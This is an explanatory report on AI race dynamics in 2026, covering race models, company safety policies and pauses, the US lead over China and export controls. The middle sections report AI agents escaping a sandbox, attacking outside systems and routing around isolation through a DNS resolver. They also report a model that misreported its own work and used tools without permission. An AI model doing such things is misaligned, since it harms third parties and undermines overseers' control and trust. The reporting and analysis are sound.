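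Even the contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule is uncertain. In the baseline, removing the contest while developers still ignore most of the danger to others closes 91 per cent of the gap. If developers first take full account of the danger their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so there is no single right way to divide the gap between them. The conclusion that a common rule is better than racing is much safer than any of these percentages.

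### What a leader would do in Gan's race

Developers in Gan's model start level, and the paper lists observable leads as an omission, but its payoff formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a lead. For a developer whose chance of winning is p, the gain from another month's head start depends on p(1 − p). This shrinks as p approaches 1, so a developer that is nearly certain to win has little to gain from speed.

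A lead has to be very long to make a developer much more careful. A developer three months ahead of two level rivals has a 39 per cent chance of the prize, which lowers the fall in hazard it requires under the formula from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent a month. A one-year lead raises its chance to 55 per cent and lowers the requirement to 7.0 per cent. A two-year lead lowers the requirement to 4.6 per cent, slightly less than the 5.0 per cent for a level race between two developers. These estimates leave out any change in the danger itself, but they suggest that a lead of a few weeks or months would hardly alter the leader's behaviour.

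In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, by contrast, the leader uses its entire lead for safety. Real AI companies seem closer to Gan's assumption, because they earn money throughout the race and earn more as their lead grows. There may be an exception near the end, if a developer believes that the first system past some threshold will decide the whole race. Then only finishing first would matter, and a clear leader could use its spare time for safety.

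The two models also seem to disagree about developers that are level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, level teams take no precautions. Gan finds that if every developer publishes its capability research at once, so that all of them stay level, they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Publication makes it impossible to pull ahead, whereas level teams in the older model can still win by cutting safety. Publishing everything would also give the research to Chinese developers, which would use up the national lead without gaining any time.

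A leader might behave differently if it could change speed during the race. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust continuously. In its cautious equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance past the safe level and then pauses.

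### Adding a Chinese rival

Gan leaves out foreign developers. Adding one would make the American common rule less effective, because takeoff under the rule lasts 69 months, 51 months longer than in the race it replaces. If Chinese developers can move as fast as American developers at full speed, the delay can't be longer than the national lead, and no estimate of that lead is close to 51 months.

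In the model, if all three developers limit research to 25 per cent of compute, they finish about four months later than in the race, and the chance of catastrophe is 66 per cent. If they limit it to 11 per cent, the delay is about ten months and the risk is 53 per cent. With a twelve-month delay, the risk is 47 per cent. A national lead of three to eight months would therefore give developers time to achieve some, but not most, of the reduction in risk from 75 per cent to 6 per cent.

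A Chinese developer would also add its own risk. Suppose one of the three developers in the model were Chinese, stayed outside the rule and kept using half its compute for research. Its third of the hazard alone would create a 37 per cent chance of catastrophe, however careful the two American companies were. In practice, it might slow down once it was far ahead, or take longer because it has fewer chips. It might also be less careful than the model assumes if it copied American capabilities without doing the safety research.

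### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

The models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one rival, and both could see the score and each other's last move.

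In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the fraction of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

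In this game, a player one step ahead could use the lead to choose Safe for two rounds before an opponent choosing Unsafe drew level.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither was confirmed. People in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 per cent group, and a separate test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices. The results about the state of the race come from analyses added afterwards.

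The strongest of these concerns imitation. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). The estimate is for players at an average position in the race.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

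The pattern also reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The estimates imply that each step of lead raised their odds of choosing it again by roughly a fifth. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate players by their previous moves finds no clear effect of position, though its estimate points towards leaders taking slightly more risk. Some of this link between leading and risk is built into the game, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. So being ahead seems to have gone with caution among players who were already cautious, and perhaps with more risk-taking among the rest.

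The setback rule makes it harder to apply the result to AI companies. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. In a real AI race, a catastrophe would harm a developer that is behind along with everyone else.

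## What have leading companies done with a lead over domestic rivals?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and stopped or delayed some training. OpenAI had the longest stop, which came after its own AI agents attacked outside computer systems. The company had no clear lead at the time. Anthropic has a written commitment to use a lead for safety, but it applies only to a much clearer lead than any American company had in late 2026.

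### What the companies promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise could give the leader a lot of time by removing its nearest rival. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects qualified, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google.

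Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, applied regardless of the company's position relative to competitors. It listed safety measures for each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the measures in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

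The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, explains the reasoning more fully. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and its commitments to delay now depend on what its competitors do.

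| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
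| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | None, though Anthropic may still choose to pause |

Anthropic's policy counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The policy therefore saves the lead for a late stage, as *Slowing AI* recommended.

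In the first commitment in the table, Anthropic promises to use its lead to gain time, but only while the lead lasts. The commitment covers competitors in any country, so the time available depends on how close the nearest one is. In autumn 2026 it would have gained almost no time even if Anthropic had reached the threshold, because Google and OpenAI were weeks behind at most and Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody was about to follow.

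The second commitment is also fragile, because a single careless competitor cancels it. Even if a law made every American developer meet a high safety standard, the commitment would not require Anthropic to wait if a Chinese developer with weak safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. The law might still require it to wait.

Anthropic has added some checks on using competition as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must include an analysis of those competitors in its risk report. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this doesn't require it to pause.

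OpenAI's equivalent clause depends on its rivals' safeguards, regardless of how far behind those rivals are. When OpenAI announced the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

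A rival many months behind could trigger OpenAI's clause by releasing a dangerous system. But OpenAI's promise is firmer than Anthropic's in one respect, because its requirements hold until the rival has released the system, while Anthropic's commitment to use its lead lapses once a competitor is about to develop one. It is unclear how long OpenAI's clause will last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

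In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

### Holding back a release

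In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had tools as good. The limited release gave the partners time to improve their defences, but it gave Anthropic no extra time for safety work, because the company's capability research continued. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June.

Because of the restriction, Anthropic gave up sales and perhaps some of the user data that helps a company improve its next model. But a company can give up a lot of revenue this way without losing any of its lead in capability.

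OpenAI was probably not far behind in hacking ability. By 20 July its unreleased agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. These events don't show when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview, but they suggest that the partners had a head start of at most three or four months before a rival had a powerful hacking model.

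### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its capability research. In July, thousands of its agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down.

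OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test how the models behaved.

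OpenAI used this time for safety. Engineers isolated risky programs from one another and from the internet, and they moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. The company also extended its automated monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are expected to stop the work. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it covers, so some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

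OpenAI's pause did not lead Anthropic, its closest competitor, to pause as well. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models did not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic's confidence may have been justified, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

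OpenAI's repairs left a gap. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and paused training again. The second pause was broader than the first, and an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models entirely. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks on the system.

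The company also expected to pause again as new problems emerged, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The second pause had lasted about four weeks.

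During that pause OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October that was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was more often dishonest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to carry on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

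The cancellation affected only the release. OpenAI planned to make later models safer and expected them to be more capable too, and its researchers could keep what they had learned from building this one. The company's guideline *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, could slow research more. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a fixed practice.

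### Why stop without a lead?

OpenAI was not clearly ahead during either pause. It had launched GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic's Fable 5, and when the second pause ended, its best public model was at most level with Anthropic's. Companies can therefore slow down without having months to spare, as OpenAI did both times.

OpenAI probably wanted to avoid blame, a motive missing from the race models, in which a catastrophe usually hurts every developer. Most of the blame falls on OpenAI when its agents attack somebody else's computers, and some of the summer's attacks had reached government websites in the United States and Australia. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

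A company has these reasons to stop whether it is first or third, so a short lead does not necessarily rule out caution. But OpenAI stopped because of visible failures and started again when it believed it had fixed them. Companies face much less pressure to stop over a danger that has not yet caused an incident, and research on such dangers may take more than a few weeks.

Rivals kept releasing models during the second pause. Google made Gemini 4 Argon public, and by the end of the pause Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The cancelled model might have scored higher than either, so OpenAI may well have lost some ground.

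If so, OpenAI recovered quickly. By late November it had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. The two pauses lasted about six weeks in total, though the first covered only part of its training, and OpenAI stayed in the leading group. Its executives still think acting alone puts the company at a large disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a company post in which co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued for rules that several developers would adopt together.

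### Anthropic's voluntary steps

At the end of November, Anthropic announced two small delays of its own. In an accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive called the company's voluntary measures first steps towards the law he was proposing (Amodei, 2026). No accident had forced the delays, so they are a better test than OpenAI's pauses of whether a company will slow down by choice.

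One step is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day period (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei suggested that a law should start with 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Researchers have to work with the previous model during the wait, so the delay matters most if the new model would have made them much faster.

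The other step delays a pretraining run by six weeks. Google took that long to match Fable 5.1, so a complete stop to development for six weeks could have used up a lead of that size. But Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. Its researchers can work on better training methods, and the run may produce a stronger model when it starts. Lifland estimates that the step delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

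Anthropic may have been slightly ahead of OpenAI when it announced these steps, but the two were too close for anyone to be sure. The steps are mainly a demonstration. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project and wants a much longer slowdown, thinks practising a waiting period is useful in itself. Practice could show, for instance, whether staff can keep a new model out of everyday research. As of early December, the steps were less than a week old, so rivals had had little time to respond.

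### The race to the top

Amodei has a broader argument for why it is good for a careful company to lead. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a safe practice is workable, and others copy it to compete for staff, customers and public approval. For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

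Amodei thinks this works best from first place, because a leader can pull others up more strongly. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader's new model gives everyone else something to catch up with. Anthropic therefore has to do more good through its example than harm by speeding up the field, and Amodei believes, judging by its record, that it has. He says it has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

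Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that its rivals join both. He thinks better practices are not worth the acceleration, because even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in first place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could keep most of the influence and cause less acceleration by staying just behind the leader. Mowshowitz is also more sceptical than Amodei about Anthropic's record, saying that the company only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

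There is some evidence that safe practices spread. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its own three months later. GovAI notes that such frameworks have since been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and the White House later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first, and Google later did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's example may not be the cause in every case, since all these companies faced the same incidents and pressure from governments.

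Most of the practices that spread barely reduce a company's lead in capability. A company can publish a policy, admit evaluators and release a model to partners first while its researchers build the next one. Stopping research has spread much less. Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's pause in August, and it adopted something far milder in November. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay.

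Weaker standards can spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a careless rival, and ten months later Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, also because of what rivals might do. Anthropic may have decided this independently of OpenAI. Even so, Anthropic, which Amodei describes as leading others to raise their standards, had concluded that it could not keep its strictest promise alone.

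## Who can spend a national lead while American companies keep racing?

No American company can spend the national lead by slowing down alone, because a domestic rival will overtake it first. The federal government could slow every American developer at once. In September 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed that, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies were free to slow down on their own.

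### A lead that no company owns

Google took six weeks to catch up with Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had stopped at that model for eight months, about the longest estimate of the national lead, it would have delayed the most advanced American model by six weeks at most. For the other six and a half months, the frontier would have advanced at its usual speed and Anthropic would have fallen further behind.

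The rest of the national lead goes unspent, and it may not last. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader in AI often helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. If they are right, American companies that race one another by releasing models also use up some of the national lead without giving anyone more time for safety.

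In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

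"No company will actually slow down," Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. He said each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. OpenAI's two pauses show that this is an exaggeration, but the pauses were much shorter than most estimates of the national lead.

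### Would a longer lead ease the pressure on companies?

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that close Chinese competition could make companies rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate, so a longer national lead would make caution easier. It also described Chinese developers as less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A rival that skips safety work can release sooner, so it should put more pressure on an American company than an equally close rival that does the work.

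American companies usually have closer rivals at home than in China. Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how much a Chinese rival adds to the risk. If we treat one of four equal competitors as Chinese and the other three as American, removing the Chinese one lowers the chance of catastrophe from 81 to 75 per cent. A common rule that delays the remaining three by up to twelve months lowers it to 47 per cent. A longer national lead would only weaken the Chinese competitor, so it should reduce the risk by less than removing that competitor would.

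The companies' conduct hasn't followed the gap closely either. Some of it fits Anthropic's claim. The company made its unconditional pledge to pause in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, when Chinese models were probably closer. But the companies have been most cautious so far later in 2026, with the gap no wider. OpenAI began its first pause within days of Kimi K3's announcement, when some commentators thought the American lead was over. In September the four biggest American developers endorsed slowing down, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

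The cyberattack by OpenAI's agents explains this better than any change in the gap. But a few episodes can't show that the gap is irrelevant, and companies might have gone further with a longer lead. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal to slow down was that China might not do the same.

### Would it make governments readier to regulate?

If officials are reluctant because the gap is narrow, warnings about China should have been less common when it was wider. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming research paper, traces those warnings back to 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB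 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Both warnings came before DeepSeek released R1, the model that persuaded many Americans that China was close.

R1 also shows how easily people can fit the argument to events. President Biden imposed basic safety reporting rules on AI companies in 2023, which is some evidence that governments regulate more readily when a rival seems distant. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it, but the timing makes it very unlikely that R1 caused the decision.

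The argument also appears in disputes that have little to do with safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the government's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

Arbel and Tokson found the same reasoning in Congress and the cabinet. Senator Ted Cruz said America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson worry that a race gives developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, whether or not the pressure on them is real.

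Both works collect examples of people using the argument, but neither shows that it decided a vote. Some of these people may also be right about the danger, as Transformer acknowledges. Still, the examples suggest that people would keep using the argument even if the lead grew, because they could switch from saying that a slowdown would let China pass to saying that it would waste a valuable advantage.

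Transformer counts Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, among the people who did most to spread the idea that America must reach powerful AI before China. He used that idea to argue for export controls, but it also gives officials a reason never to spend the lead that the controls are meant to produce, which puts Anthropic in an awkward position.

### What officials said in September 2026

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Johnson replied on television the next day. He said he would bring the House back from recess to vote "if we had a solution", but that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium. He pointed out that the companies disagreed about what the safeguards should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He also wanted safety measures that would preserve America's edge, since losing it would threaten national security.

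Two days later he said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and should slow down if they wanted to. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he supported independent auditors and more openness from developers. He rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other. So he was not against all regulation, but audits and disclosure need not slow capability research, so they would spend little of the national lead.

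*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the companies of warning about extinction while asking the government to shield them from liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and said AI companies "can slow down any time they want to". He also thought the race with China mattered more than almost anything else, saying in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter".

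On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked why business leaders would request regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and had stopped Anthropic from doing harm. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports his argument that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Amodei's reasoning is close to the opposite, because he treats part of a lead as time that America can use.

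Other politicians disagreed. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow development.

Johnson's two claims are hard to combine. If every leading American company took his advice and slowed down voluntarily, the lead over China would shrink as fast as it would under an equally strict moratorium. He could fairly answer that companies can speed up again at once if China gets close, whereas Congress may take months to repeal a law. But a voluntary slowdown is likely to be short, because each company has to worry about the others getting ahead.

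Holding developers liable, as Bessent insists, could achieve part of what a common rule would. In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. That threshold would fall to 0.0275 if each developer had to pay for all the losses its system caused the other two, and to 0.0025 under a common rule. The threshold is much higher under liability than under a common rule because the developers would still be competing for the prize. Liability also works only if the company that caused a disaster can pay for it, and no company could pay for the extinction that Bessent was talking about.

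*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives a different reason to distrust self-regulation. Karpf thinks a few companies racing for customers and investors under almost no rules will produce the worst possible results. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He would let neither Amodei nor the industry set the pace, which leaves the government to set it.

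The administration paid some attention to the danger. In October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported plans for a channel for AI emergencies. By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would share methods of testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

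### Company races and country races in simulation games

Nobody has yet seen how companies and governments behave when AI is about to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game, Intelligence Rising, that tries to simulate it. People usually play in four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divide their research effort among items on a technology tree, including safety research. They may keep some of this secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

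The researchers drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. They reported frequencies mainly in words rather than numbers.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed through companies, for example by funding them | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, often after taking control of companies | A large minority |
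| The team or alliance in second place attacked the leader | Quite a few |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the final system jointly | Few, and defections were common |
| A team delayed deploying the final system because of safety concerns | Never |

The last result is striking because the facilitators explicitly offered delay as an option in almost every game. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but as the final system came within reach, they either left safety research until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

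Some games came close to producing a national lead that nobody used for safety. When both governments stayed largely out of the way, American companies tended to be ahead of Chinese ones in the race to the final system. The American companies often neglected safety as they raced one another, and sometimes the Chinese side responded with force. Government involvement didn't guarantee caution either. American government teams tended to focus on competition with China, and their policies usually came too late.

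These results are better evidence of how a race can crowd out safety than of how often it would. Three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the study, and they acknowledge they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game is to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had a reason to make racing tempting and dangerous.

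The rules may also explain part of the result on delay. Several teams often reached the final system on the last turn, so a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to benefit. A team of two or three players also has no employees who might resign and no real victims, while OpenAI had to worry about such things when it paused training in 2026. But at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many of them knew the risks well, yet none of the teams waited.

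## Do export controls lengthen the national lead?

Export controls probably lengthen the American lead over China, because Chinese developers need far more chips than they can get. Nobody has shown by how many months. Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes tighter controls than America had at the time. The controls also leave American companies free to use any extra months to build stronger models.

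### How a shortage of chips becomes a lead

According to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, the United States took the decisive step in October 2022, when it restricted the chips that developers use for frontier AI. It added more limits in 2023 and 2024. The chip controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best processors, and controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese factories from producing equally good ones. Anthropic reports that China still has no access to machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

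This is why Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA. Huawei's output could still grow in 2027, but NVIDIA's is growing faster, so that percentage should halve.

A developer needs compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers. With fewer chips, it tests fewer ideas, trains smaller models or takes longer to train them, and has less capacity to sell. It also finds fewer ways to save compute, since finding them takes experiments too. Anthropic expects a chip shortage to hurt more as AI models do more of the research, because those models also run on chips.

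Parrack estimates that extra compute makes a leading American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast. If nothing else mattered, a Chinese developer would need a year to cover what the American one covered in a little over six months, so the national lead would grow by roughly five or six months every year.

The measured lead hasn't grown the way the estimate of research speed implies, and on cyber tasks it shrank between 2025 and 2026. Either the estimate is too high, or Chinese developers make up most of the difference in other ways.

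### Chips that reach China anyway

Smuggling is one of those ways. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. One and a half large nuclear reactors supply about that much power.

Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country where a server goes next, while China records the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Some of the servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that come through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000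 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells detailed versions of these data, so it gains from interest in the subject. Prosecutors have found large cases too. Anthropic cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

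A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the US Commerce Department, decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips from a foreign owner without a licence, although it needed one to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

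The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will supply a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

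The threshold for "a large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). NVIDIA's H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that work as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips among them.

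The rule has gaps. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those run by ByteDance and Alibaba, so inspectors would have to check that nobody uses the chips in these systems to train language models. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

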